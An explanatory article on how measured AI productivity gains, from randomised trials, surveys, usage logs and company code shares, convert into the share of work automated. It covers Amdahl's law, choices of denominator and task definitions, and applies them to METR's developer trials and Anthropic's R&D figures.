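# Converting Measured AI Productivity Gains into Shares of Work Automated

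## Speedups, time savings and the question forecasters ask of them

Researchers who study AI at work mostly report how much faster people finish tasks with AI, or how much time it saves them. People who forecast AI development or economic growth want to know what share of work AI has automated. Converting a speedup or time saving into that share takes a formula and some assumptions about how the work divides up, and researchers disagree about which formula is right.

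If a company's engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, they need only two thirds of the hours for the same work. A forecaster can't conclude from this that AI has automated one third of the engineering. The speedup would be the same if AI took over a third of the work entirely and left the rest unchanged, so that the engineers could stop doing that third, or if AI made every task somewhat faster but still needed the engineers for each one.

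### What researchers measure

The most direct measurement is time per task in a randomised trial. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, randomly split 95 freelance programmers into two groups and asked each programmer to write a simple web server that passed twelve automatic tests. One group had GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group took 161.

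*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 jobs in their own software projects, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every job whether they could use AI. Jobs where AI was allowed took 19% longer. METR, the organisation that ran the trial, measures what AI systems can do. It began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

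Companies more often count output over a period. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pooled three randomised trials with 4,867 developers and found that an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26%. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) had no control group, so it compared each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers' output in different weeks over a 43-week period. In the weeks they used Copilot most, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for review) than in weeks without it, at equal coding time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a before-and-after comparison at one firm with newer tools, found that pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold between early 2025 and April 2026. An increase in pull requests equals a speedup only if their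 size stays the same, and AI may change their size.

Surveys are cheaper than either. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had sped up their work, the median answer was 3x. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) asked how long a one-day job takes with AI, and about a quarter of respondents answered six hours, which is a 1.33x speedup on an eight-hour day. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports a much smaller effect, a 3.8% cut in working time among people who had used AI in the previous week, partly because it counts all their work, including work done without AI. Self-reports can also differ from measured times. Becker and colleagues found that developers were 19% slower with AI, but those developers believed it had shortened their jobs by 20%.

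A fourth method is to estimate speedups from usage logs. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, a coding agent. It had an AI model estimate how long the work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then divided that estimate by the time the staff had actually spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. They cover only tasks for which people chose to use AI, so METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the speedup of the whole job. Epoch AI, a research institute, applies the same kind of estimate to finished pull requests in a public OpenAI code repository.

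The last kind of measurement involves no human worker. Evaluators give an AI system a set of tasks and record its success rate, the share of attempts good enough to use. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, graders preferred the output of GPT-5, a 2025 model, to the human expert's in 39% of cases. A success rate leaves out the time somebody spends finding out which attempts succeeded and redoing the others, so it is not a direct measure of automation, even though the AI works alone.

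None of these methods directly measures the share of work automated. METR acknowledges that even estimates from randomised trials are somewhat hard to map to the downstream quantities it cares about.

### The arithmetic of speedup and time saving

Two quantities recur throughout this literature. *Uplift*, written U, is the factor by which AI raises what a person gets done in a given time. *Time saving* is the share of the former working time that the same work no longer needs. Each follows from the other:

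time saving = 1 − 1/U

U = 1/(1 − time saving)

Work that takes 40% less time takes 0.6 of the old time, so the uplift U is 1/0.6, or 1.67x. An uplift of 2x is a time saving of 50%, and an uplift of 4x is a saving of 75%. If work takes 19% longer, the uplift is 1/1.19, or 0.84x.

Uplift rises increasingly fast as the time saving approaches 100%. Going from 2x to 4x doubles the uplift but adds only 25 percentage points of time saving, from 50% to 75%. Peng and colleagues report a time saving with a 95% interval of 21% to 89%, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.3x to 9x.

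"40% faster" can mean that the work takes 40% less time, which is an uplift of 1.67x, or that people get 40% more done per hour, which is 1.4x. The gap between the two readings widens as the percentage grows. Lijo lists an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023) in which writing tasks took 40% less time with AI. The Microsoft engineers' 40.5% increase in pull requests is an uplift of 1.4x, if pull requests accurately measure output.

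| Reported as "faster" | If it means less time | If it means more output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.20x (17% less time) |
| 40% | 1.67x | 1.40x (29% less time) |
| 55.8% | 2.26x | 1.56x (36% less time) |
| 75% | 4x | 1.75x (43% less time) |

The 55.8% row comes from Peng and colleagues, who describe their Copilot group as 55.8% faster. Their times, 71.17 minutes against 160.89, show that the group took 55.8% less time, so the uplift was 2.26x and output per hour rose by 126%. Yet they also call the figure a 55.8% increase in productivity and compare it with the participants' own guesses of a 35% productivity gain as if both were in the same unit. This error has had many chances to spread, because no productivity figure recurs more often in the literature that *Vibe Coding* (2026) reviews, where every later extension to a broader population produced a lower figure. *Echoes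 of AI* (2025), another randomised trial, reports a 30.7% shorter median completion time, which converts directly to 1.44x, but also says habitual AI users were about 59.6% faster, which means 2.5x if it refers to time saved and 1.6x if it refers to rate. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" properly refers to a rate, while the number they report is a change in time.

Averaging speedups causes a smaller problem of the same sort. If AI doubles the speed of one one-hour job and quadruples the speed of another, the two take 45 minutes instead of 120. That is an uplift of 2.67x, although the average of 2 and 4 is 3. Lijo reanalysed the 246 jobs in the trial by Becker and colleagues and found a slowdown of 19% using the typical ratio of times (a geometric mean) and 24% using the ratio of average times. The ratio of average times is the right measure for shares of working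 hours because it compares all the hours with AI to all the hours without.

### What a task is

Each of these measurements depends on what counts as a task, and researchers define tasks very differently. Peng and colleagues used one set exercise. Becker and colleagues used issues, meaning bug reports, feature requests or other work the developers wanted to do anyway. They asked for issues of at most two hours and had developers split longer ones. The GDPval tasks that Lijo analyses take a human expert nearly seven hours on average. Economists often use O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, where a single task can cover preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and financial statements.

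A METR note on definitions of uplift points out that there is no canonical way to divide working time into tasks, so a speedup on a narrow task may not carry over to the broader task that contains it. For example, a chatbot may let an office worker write a memo from ready source material five times as fast without speeding up work on the invoices in the same O*NET entry.

The number of tasks AI affects also depends partly on how the job is divided. If an engineer's job is listed as two tasks, documents and code, and AI helps with the code, it affects one task in two. If someone then splits code into design, writing, testing and debugging, the same AI affects four tasks in five, though the engineer's hours have not changed. Shares of tasks, hours and pay are therefore different measures, and a claim that AI has automated 30% of a job is hard to use until its author says which share the 30%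 refers to.

### Why forecasters want a share

Forecasters of AI timelines have to estimate how the capability of AI systems affects the pace of AI research, and forecasters of growth have to estimate how it affects GDP. In both cases, the share of work automated links capability to the outcome.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* gives a simple version of the connection between productivity gains and the share of work automated. In its model, capability is effective compute, the computing power behind the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. As effective compute grows, the automated share of research tasks, f, climbs an S-shaped curve towards 1. Human researchers work only on the remaining fraction, 1 − f, so L researchers supply each of those tasks with L/(1 − f) of labour. At f = 50%, each remaining task gets twice the labour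 it had before automation. The extra labour improves the algorithms, which raises effective compute, which raises f again.

Forecasters cannot use a trial result directly as f in that loop. A trial measures how certain people performed on certain tasks with one generation of tools, while forecasters need to know how much human work is left at each level of capability. Trial results can still help set the curve's starting point. METR lists uplift trials, transcripts and estimates from AI companies' staff as ways to find today's f. For January 2026, it assumes an f between 25% and 50%, which in this model is equivalent to an uplift between 1.33x and 2x. This conversion holds only under the model's premises.

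Growth estimates also require combining a speedup with a share of work. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), whose calculation METR retraces, estimated that Anthropic's Claude cuts the time for a task by 80% where people use it. To estimate the effect on the whole economy, they combined that figure with the share of work on which people regularly use Claude, about 11% when weighted by pay, and got a gain of roughly 17% in aggregate productivity. Their 11% includes any work that AI regularly helps with, which is a lower bar than automation.

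### An engineer's day

METR illustrates the definitions with an example that covers most of the conversions. A software engineer works eight hours. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests but doesn't change the speed of writing documents.

The *affected share*, a, is the share of pre-AI working time that went to tasks AI speeds up at all. Here it is four hours in eight, or 50%. The *task-level speedup*, g, is the factor by which AI cuts human time on those tasks, here 2. The work that used to take eight hours now takes six, four for the documents and two for the code, so the uplift, U, is 8/6, or 1.33x, and the time saving is 25%. Amdahl's law is the general formula for getting U from a and g. A reader of usage logs could easily mistake g for U and credit the engineer with a 2x uplift.

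In another version of the example, AI writes two of the four pull requests by itself, well enough that nobody has to check them, and doesn't help with the other two. The engineer again needs six hours.

| | AI doubles coding speed | AI writes half the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on documents | 4 | 4 |
| Hours on code | 2 | 2 |
| Affected share of hours (a) | 50% | 25% |
| Task-level speedup (g) | 2 | infinite |
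| Uplift (U) | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| Time saving | 25% | 25% |
| Share of former hours on tasks that need no human time | 0% | 25% |

The *automated share*, f, is the share of work that no longer needs human time. In the second column, f is 25% of hours however it is counted. In the first column, the engineer still works on every document and pull request, so f is zero if we count fully automated tasks and 25% if we count human hours saved. Forecasters have used both methods. A trial that timed the whole day would record six hours for either column.

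## What counts as an automated share of work

The automated share of the engineer's day was zero when counting only tasks that need no human work, and 25% when counting all the hours saved. Published figures vary more widely because "X% automated" can mean any of four things. At law firms, for example, "automated" contract review could mean that AI is able to review contracts alone, whether or not any firm lets it, or that some firms use AI on some contracts. It could also mean that firms routinely leave contracts to AI, with no lawyer spending time on them, or that AI marks up contracts that a lawyer then reads.

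A task is *automatable* if AI could do it well enough with no human time, and *automated* where AI routinely does so. It is *augmented* where AI contributes but a person still spends time on it. Evidence that AI does a task somewhere shows adoption, but not how often AI does the task or how much help it needs.

Economists' measures of "exposure" to AI set an even lower bar than "automatable" does. The economist Gans explains in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that they count tasks a language model could help people finish faster. He treats them as showing where the technology might apply. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, refines this by weighting each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance within the job. If Claude succeeds 80% of the time at a task that makes up half a job, and can't do the rest, it can perform 40% of that job. This still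 measures what Claude can do, and employers may have handed over much less.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses separate inputs for these claims in a model of the US economy up to 2030. It distinguishes a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as reviewing one contract, and people adopt AI instance by instance. Each scenario sets the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it on them, and how much of that use automates the work instead of augmenting it. Suppose AI affects 40% of tasks, firms use it for half the instances of those tasks, and 60% of that use needs no human time. If all instances count equally, firms use AI in 20% of the work, with 12% automated and 8% augmented. The automated share is therefore 12%, though a headline could mistakenly report it as 40% or 20%.

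### Automation, augmentation and the cases between

Many tasks fall between full automation and light assistance. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of over sixty tasks that make up AI research and development, and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
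| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2, "assists" | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews all of it |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, "leads" | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, "autonomous" | The whole task | Little or nothing |

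Only level 5 is automation in the strict sense, and levels 2 to 4 are augmentation. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are quite subjective. The levels describe who does what, so they don't determine how much human time a task still takes. One level 4 task could need ten seconds of supervision and another could need two hours.

Suppose a task used to take an hour, and a person now approves each AI result in ten seconds. The task is at level 4, so a count of fully automated tasks gives it zero, but measured in hours, AI has removed 99.7% of the work. Measuring in hours is better for most purposes, because ten seconds in an hour makes almost no difference to how much people can get done. The approval time starts to matter when volume grows. At ten seconds each, one person can approve 2,880 results in an eight-hour day, and producing more takes a second person, however fast the AI is. Anthropic's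 *When AI builds itself* reports a similar problem, in which human code review became a bottleneck as AI increased the amount of code.

Tasks that nobody did before AI pose a different problem. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes may be valuable, but they replaced no human hours, so a forecaster who adds four years to the hours automated will overstate the total.

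Ordinary software has done some tasks for decades, such as translating a programmer's code into processor instructions. These tasks need no human time, but they would score 0 on Epoch AI's scale because AI adds nothing to them. Whether they belong in the automated share depends on the baseline. A measure of how much human work AI has taken over should exclude them from both the numerator and the denominator, because people weren't doing them when AI arrived. Including them in both would raise the share without any change in what AI does. Korinek and colleagues use a 2024 baseline and exclude later productivity growth in tasks that machines already performed by then.

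### The choice of denominator

Even when everyone agrees which tasks AI has automated, the percentage depends on the total used as the denominator. In the earlier example, an engineer's AI writes two of the day's four pull requests on its own. The engineer might use the two free hours to write two more documents. The AI might also write ten small pull requests that nobody would have bothered with before and nobody needs to check.

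| Denominator | Calculation | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task (documents, code) | 0 of 2 fully automated | 0% |
| Pre-AI hours | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Current human hours | 0 of 8 | 0% |
| Pull requests now produced | 12 of 14 | 86% |

Current human hours always give zero for fully automated tasks, because nobody spends time on them any more. They also mislead for augmented tasks. In the version of the example where AI doubles coding speed, code now takes two hours of six. If a survey asked what share of their time people spend on AI-assisted work, the engineer would answer 33%, although the affected share of pre-AI hours is 50%. If AI made coding ten times as fast, the answer would drop to 9%, and the affected share would still be 50%. Given the current share c and the task-level speedup g, the affected share is

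a = cg / (cg + 1 − c)

With c = 1/3 and g = 2, this returns 50%.

Units of output err in the other direction, because AI makes some kinds of output so much easier to produce that people produce far more of them. Pre-AI hours are the best denominator for measuring how much labour AI has replaced, since neither new output nor a change in how people spend their day can alter them. Researchers can also weight those hours by pay. However, a fixed baseline becomes outdated. Korinek and colleagues describe an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of "today's cognitive work" by 2030, but by then people may be spending much of their time on work that isn't in that total.

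### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish shares of code more often than shares of hours. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution misses some of Claude's lines and because other software automatically generated some of the rest.

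Estimates of AI's share of the code at Anthropic have depended heavily on which code is counted. In autumn 2025, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Redwood put the share of merged lines at about 50%, and thought the share of all useful code, including single-use scripts, was probably closer to 90%. In January 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Microsoft's chief executive had put his company's share at about 30% in April 2025. Google's 75% figure is a share of new code. Readers can't rank the companies by these percentages without knowing that they counted the same kinds of code in the same way.

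None of these figures is a share of labour removed. Engineers at Anthropic still direct and review the code that Claude writes, and writing code was only ever part of their job. If 80% of lines meant 80% of hours, Anthropic's engineers would be working five times as fast, and 90% would make it ten. Redwood Research guessed that even a true 90% would mean less than a 2x speedup, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of low-value code. A commenter on the post expected at least 4x, because engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge. They disagree about how much the additional code is worth, which a share of lines doesn't measure. Redwood Research's more general point, that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speedup, holds on either view.

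The 80% share doesn't by itself establish that people write less code than they used to. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude writes 80% of that, the other 20% is 1.6 times what the engineer merged per day in 2024. Hand-written code has probably still fallen, because some of the 20% is surely also machine-written, and Anthropic quotes an employee who had written no code for about five months.

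Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is closer to what forecasters want, because it covers research as well as code. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September 2026 as a measure of how much AI research and development AI performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built this prototype from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale. By August, 26% of the work was at level 4, where Claude "leads" the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

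So for the same company in the same month, the automated share is zero if it means work without people, 26% if it means work that AI leads, and over 90% if it means work to which AI contributes large parts. To convert the index into hours, a forecaster would also need to know how much human time remains at each level. Suppose the percentages are shares of pre-AI hours, with 26% at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below. If level 4 work still needs 10% of its former human time, level 3 work needs 60% and the rest needs all of it, the total is

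0.26 × 0.1 + 0.64 × 0.6 + 0.10 = 0.51

That is a time saving of 49%, or an uplift of about 2x. If work at level 4 still takes 30% of the original time and work at level 3 takes 90%, the saving is only 25% and the uplift 1.33x. Anthropic's percentages are compatible with both results.

The index may also rise faster than human time falls. A task that needs slightly less direction than before can move from level 3 to level 4 and add its full weight to the 26%, even if the researcher saves only a few minutes. The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months is good evidence that researchers at Anthropic delegate much more than they did, but it doesn't mean that AI removed a quarter of their work. The ratings are another source of error. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to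 evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If a newer model rates more generously than an older one, the index rises even if the work hasn't changed.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided an outside check on a different quantity, the rate of progress, using internal data and staff interviews. Its main finding, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), was that development was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The rate of progress also depends on computing power and on how research turns labour into results, so the finding can't confirm or refute the 26%. It is also hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, responded that AI is speeding up the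 company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A more basic objection is that automating some of a job's tasks also changes the rest of the job. Gans discusses Amodei's May 2026 remark that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. For example, AI might take over 36 hours of a lawyer's 40-hour week. If cheaper legal services then bring in ten times as many clients, the lawyer spends all 40 hours on the kind of work that used to take four. If they bring in no new clients, the firm needs a tenth as many lawyers. The automated share is 90% of former hours in both cases, so it can't be used to predict how many lawyers keep their jobs.

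The remaining tasks can change too. In work with Avi Goldfarb, Gans models jobs in which a weak result on one task lowers the value of all the others. When AI takes over some tasks, a worker with a fixed amount of time does the rest better. For example, a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans gives more attention to difficult diagnoses. Measuring time saved does not capture this gain, because the radiologist works as long as before. Employers may also reorganize the job. A hospital could have one person both consult with physicians and monitor the AI, or assign each task to a different specialist.

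AI's effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks it takes over, as well as how many. Gans cites David Autor and Neil Thompson, who separate the expert parts of an occupation from the rest. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining job is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If the software takes over the most demanding part, more people can do the job, so employment can rise while wages fall. The same automated share could therefore raise wages and reduce employment in one occupation and do the reverse in another.

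These are strong reasons not to read a share of tasks as a share of jobs lost, but weaker objections to using the share as one input to a model that represents the other effects separately. Gans himself thinks analysis by task is the right place to start. Korinek and colleagues combine the share with separate inputs for how widely people use AI, how much it raises productivity on each task and how many new tasks for people appear per task automated, so a critic can say which input is wrong. They acknowledge that their model leaves out bundles and that everyone within each of its two groups of occupations earns the same wage. The model therefore can't show what happens to the clerk's pay, but if the quality of the remaining work improves only slightly, it can still estimate how much more the economy produces under a given scenario.

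Forecasters of AI research also care mostly about total output, so the main objection to their approach is that the list of tasks may go out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising key findings, which human researchers need but AI systems may not if they can communicate in other ways. An index that kept the memo on its list could stay below 100% even after people had stopped working on AI research altogether.

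## Inverting Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law relates the speedup of a whole job to the speedup of its parts. Gene Amdahl proposed it in 1967 for computers with many processors. If a tenth of a program has to run on one processor, the program can run at most ten times as fast, however many processors share the rest. Forecasters apply the same arithmetic to people's working time, with AI in place of the extra processors. Solving the equation in reverse converts a measured uplift into the share of work automated.

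### From the engineer's day to a formula

The engineer in the earlier example worked eight hours, half on documents and half on code, and AI doubled the speed of the coding. As shares of the old day, the documents still take 0.5, and the code now takes 0.5/2, or 0.25. The same work therefore takes 0.75 of a day, and the uplift is 1/0.75, or 1.33x. With a for the affected share and g for the speedup on it, the general formula is

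U = 1/((1 − a) + a/g)

The term 1 − a is the time that AI doesn't affect, and a/g is the time that the rest of the work takes with AI. As g grows, a/g shrinks towards zero and U approaches 1/(1 − a). For the engineer this limit is 2x, because four hours of work on documents would remain even if coding took no time.

A job with more kinds of task needs a term for each kind. Each term is the task's share of the old hours divided by its own speedup, and the overall speedup is the reciprocal of the sum of these terms. This is a weighted harmonic mean, which *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026), a guide to averaging computer benchmarks, recommends when total running time matters.

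The weights must be shares of the hours people worked before AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI at 4x speed and four hours in meetings, for a total uplift of 2.5x. Coding is half of the current day, but the earlier formula for converting current hours into pre-AI hours gives an affected share of 80%. Using 50% in Amdahl's law would give an uplift of only 1.6x.

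### Solving for the share

Amdahl's law can also be written as

1/U = 1 − a(1 − 1/g)

which rearranges to

a = (1 − 1/U)/(1 − 1/g)

For the engineer, this is 0.25/0.5, or 50%. If AI takes over the affected tasks so completely that they need no human time, 1/g is zero and the affected share is also the automated share:

f = 1 − 1/U

The right-hand side is the time saving, so this formula treats the share of time saved as the share of work automated. The table compares that share with the affected share when AI makes tasks only five times as fast.

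| Uplift (U) | Automated share, if the tasks need no human time | Affected share, if AI makes the tasks 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 17% | 21% |
| 1.33x | 25% | 31% |
| 2x | 50% | 63% |
| 4x | 75% | 94% |
| 10x | 90% | impossible |
| 20x | 95% | impossible |

The last two rows are impossible at g = 5 because a job can't speed up by more than its most accelerated part. A large error in a high uplift barely changes the share, since the shares for 10x and 20x differ by five percentage points.

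METR's simplified timelines model, which Thomas Kwa wrote up in February 2026, assumes an automated share of 25% to 50% for January 2026 and uses the short formula to convert it into an uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, so neither range is a measurement. In his model, f can also be calculated from employees' own estimates of their uplift, provided they describe AI's help as extra workers rather than faster ones. The model assumes that AI does its tasks so fast that nobody waits for it, and that extra output on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. Other forecasters relax the second assumption.

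The short formula's result can differ greatly from what people normally mean by automation. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who use the company's most capable internal model rated themselves in a recent survey as about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The formula converts 12x into a 92% share of work automated, and 6x into 83%. Yet human researchers still control the work, and much of the acceleration comes from using AI as a research assistant.

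The 12x comes from informal Slack polls and interviews and may well be too high. It is also an average of speedups, which can overstate the time saved. If half the staff work at 2x and the other half at 22x, the mean is 12x, but together they save 73% of their old hours rather than 92%. Even if every employee worked at exactly 12x, the formula wouldn't show that AI had automated 92% of Anthropic's research tasks.

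### One uplift, many shares

Suppose a team needs 30 hours for a set of jobs without AI and 20 hours with it. The uplift, U, is 1.5x, and 1 − 1/U is 33%. Each row of this table gives one way to get that result.

| Share of old hours that AI affects | Speedup on them | Share of old hours on tasks that need no human time | Highest uplift if AI made those same tasks instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | infinite | 33% | 1.5x |
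| 42% | 5x | 0% | 1.7x |
| 67% | 2x | 0% | 3x |
| 100% | 1.5x | 0% | no limit |

AI removes ten hours in every row. So 1 − 1/U measures the share of human time that AI removes from a fixed set of tasks, which is the affected share multiplied by the average time saving on the affected tasks. The first row is the only one where this equals the share of tasks automated, because all its savings come from whole tasks.

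A forecaster who only needs to know how much a fixed staff can get done today can ignore the difference, because the answer is 1.5x in every case. The difference matters once the forecaster extrapolates from 33% as a point on a curve of task automation. In the first row, the team gains nothing more until AI can do other tasks. In the last row, the team could keep speeding up as the same tools improve, although AI hasn't yet automated any tasks.

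The formula 1 − 1/U doesn't give a reliable maximum for the share of tasks automated either. Suppose AI completely takes over half of the 30 hours of work, but the people doing the other half now need 20 hours instead of 15 because they don't know the code that AI wrote. The total is again 20 hours, so the formula gives 33%, though AI has automated half the tasks. The formula gives a maximum only if AI doesn't slow any of the remaining work.

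### Premises behind the formula

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same job, so the list of tasks has to stay the same. But people with faster tools often take on work they would otherwise have skipped. When METR checked its transcript estimates against human judgments, one staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. Suppose the same percentage applies to someone who uses AI to finish in two hours what would have taken ten. The formula gives an automated share of 80%. But only 5.3 of the ten hours replace work the person would have done anyway, and comparing the two hours with 5.3 instead of ten lowers the share to 62%.

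The law also adds up the times of separate steps, which works only if people do one thing at a time. Suppose two jobs would each take an hour without AI. With an AI agent, each takes 30 minutes of a developer's attention and 30 minutes in which the agent works alone. If the developer waits for the agent, both jobs together take two hours, so the measured uplift is 1x and the share is zero. If the developer does other work while the agent runs, the two jobs take only one hour of the developer's time, for an uplift of 2x and a share of 50%. The METR employee with the highest ratio of time saved ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR thinks its first developer trial may have understated AI's effect by not accounting for parallel work, but cautions that the extra tasks people complete this way may be worth less.

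Checking AI's work adds a term to the law. If v is the time spent on checking and waiting, as a share of the old total, then

1/U = (1 − a) + a/g + v

In the second version of the engineer's day, AI wrote two of the four pull requests alone, and the day's work took six hours. If the engineer spends 15 minutes checking each of those two, the work takes 6.5 hours and 1 − 1/U falls from 25% to 19%. Under the strict definition, the automated share falls to zero because the engineer spends some time on every pull request. Someone who knows v can add it back to the numerator to recover the affected share, but v can't be calculated from a trial that records only total times.

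Some waiting, such as for a training run to finish, takes calendar time but no human hours. A forecaster who defines uplift in terms of projects finished per year has to use shares of calendar time throughout, because a researcher whose own work becomes ten times as fast still waits just as long for each run.

The last premise is that the work has the same quality with and without AI. If an engineer spends the hour that AI saves on tests that nobody would otherwise have written, the job takes as long as before and the formula gives a share of zero. If the AI's code is worse, the formula counts a saving that may be lost later to fixing the code. Kwa (2026) needs a similar assumption to convert Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code into an uplift for researchers. In a July note, he assumes that a line of code today has the same quality and verbosity as one written before 2025.

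### METR's developer trials as inputs

METR's two randomised trials of open-source developers come closer to meeting these premises than most evidence does, because the developers described each job before they knew whether they could use AI on it. AI therefore couldn't change which jobs were included, although it could still change how thoroughly the developers did them.

The 16 developers in the 2025 trial had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the jobs took about two hours each. Jobs were randomly assigned, so that developers could use any AI tools they liked on 136 of them and none on the other 110. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before each assignment, the developer predicted how long the job would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues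 used these predictions to correct for differences in difficulty, which reduced the gap in average times from 34% to 19%.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second trial has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Each trial's result is a percentage change in time, so the formula only reverses its sign.

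| Developers | Change in time with AI (95% interval for the 2025 trial; interval as reported for the second) | Uplift | 1 − 1/U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x | −19% (−39% to −2%) |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% (−38% to +9%) | 1.22x | 18% (−9% to 38%) |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% (−15% to +9%) | 1.04x | 4% (−9% to 15%) |

The share of tasks that AI automates can't be negative, so the −19% means only that total human time rose. AI may still have taken over part of the work, and screen recordings from 74 of the jobs suggest that it did. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for the AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial's result is the net of the work AI removed and the work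 it added, so it can't show how large either was.

The trial measured the effect of being allowed to use AI, and in the recordings developers used it on only about 84% of the jobs where they were allowed to. If the other jobs took their normal time, the effect on the jobs where developers did use AI was closer to −23%. The result also covers only part of a developer's work. If coding jobs like these take up half of a developer's week, even the 18% from the returning developers is only 9% of working hours.

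The second trial's small shares are probably too low, partly because developers held back some tasks. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and more developers were now unwilling to do half their work without AI. Some of those who joined were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of those. METR considers the results only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown since the first trial.

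In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the outside analyst TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks matter. TFD reanalysed the public data and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest, and the highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the high end of those in the data, which raised the overall speedup to 20%. TFD deliberately chose high values and doesn't present the 20% as a best guess.

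Even so, the true figure could be well above 20%, because the tasks developers held back may be very different from the ones they submitted. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and holds back one of these 20-hour tasks. The share measured in the trial is 4%, but across all eleven tasks AI cuts 40 hours of work to 21.2, a share of 47%. These times are based on one developer's guess about one kind of task, but the example shows that leaving a few large tasks out of a trial can make the measured share far too low.

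### The share that has to stay human

Amdahl's law also limits future uplift. If humans must do a share h of the work however good AI becomes, uplift cannot exceed 1/h. The limit is 4x if h is 25%, 20x if h is 5% and 100x if h is 1%. Long-run forecasts therefore depend heavily on h, and a common objection to them is that nobody has measured h directly.

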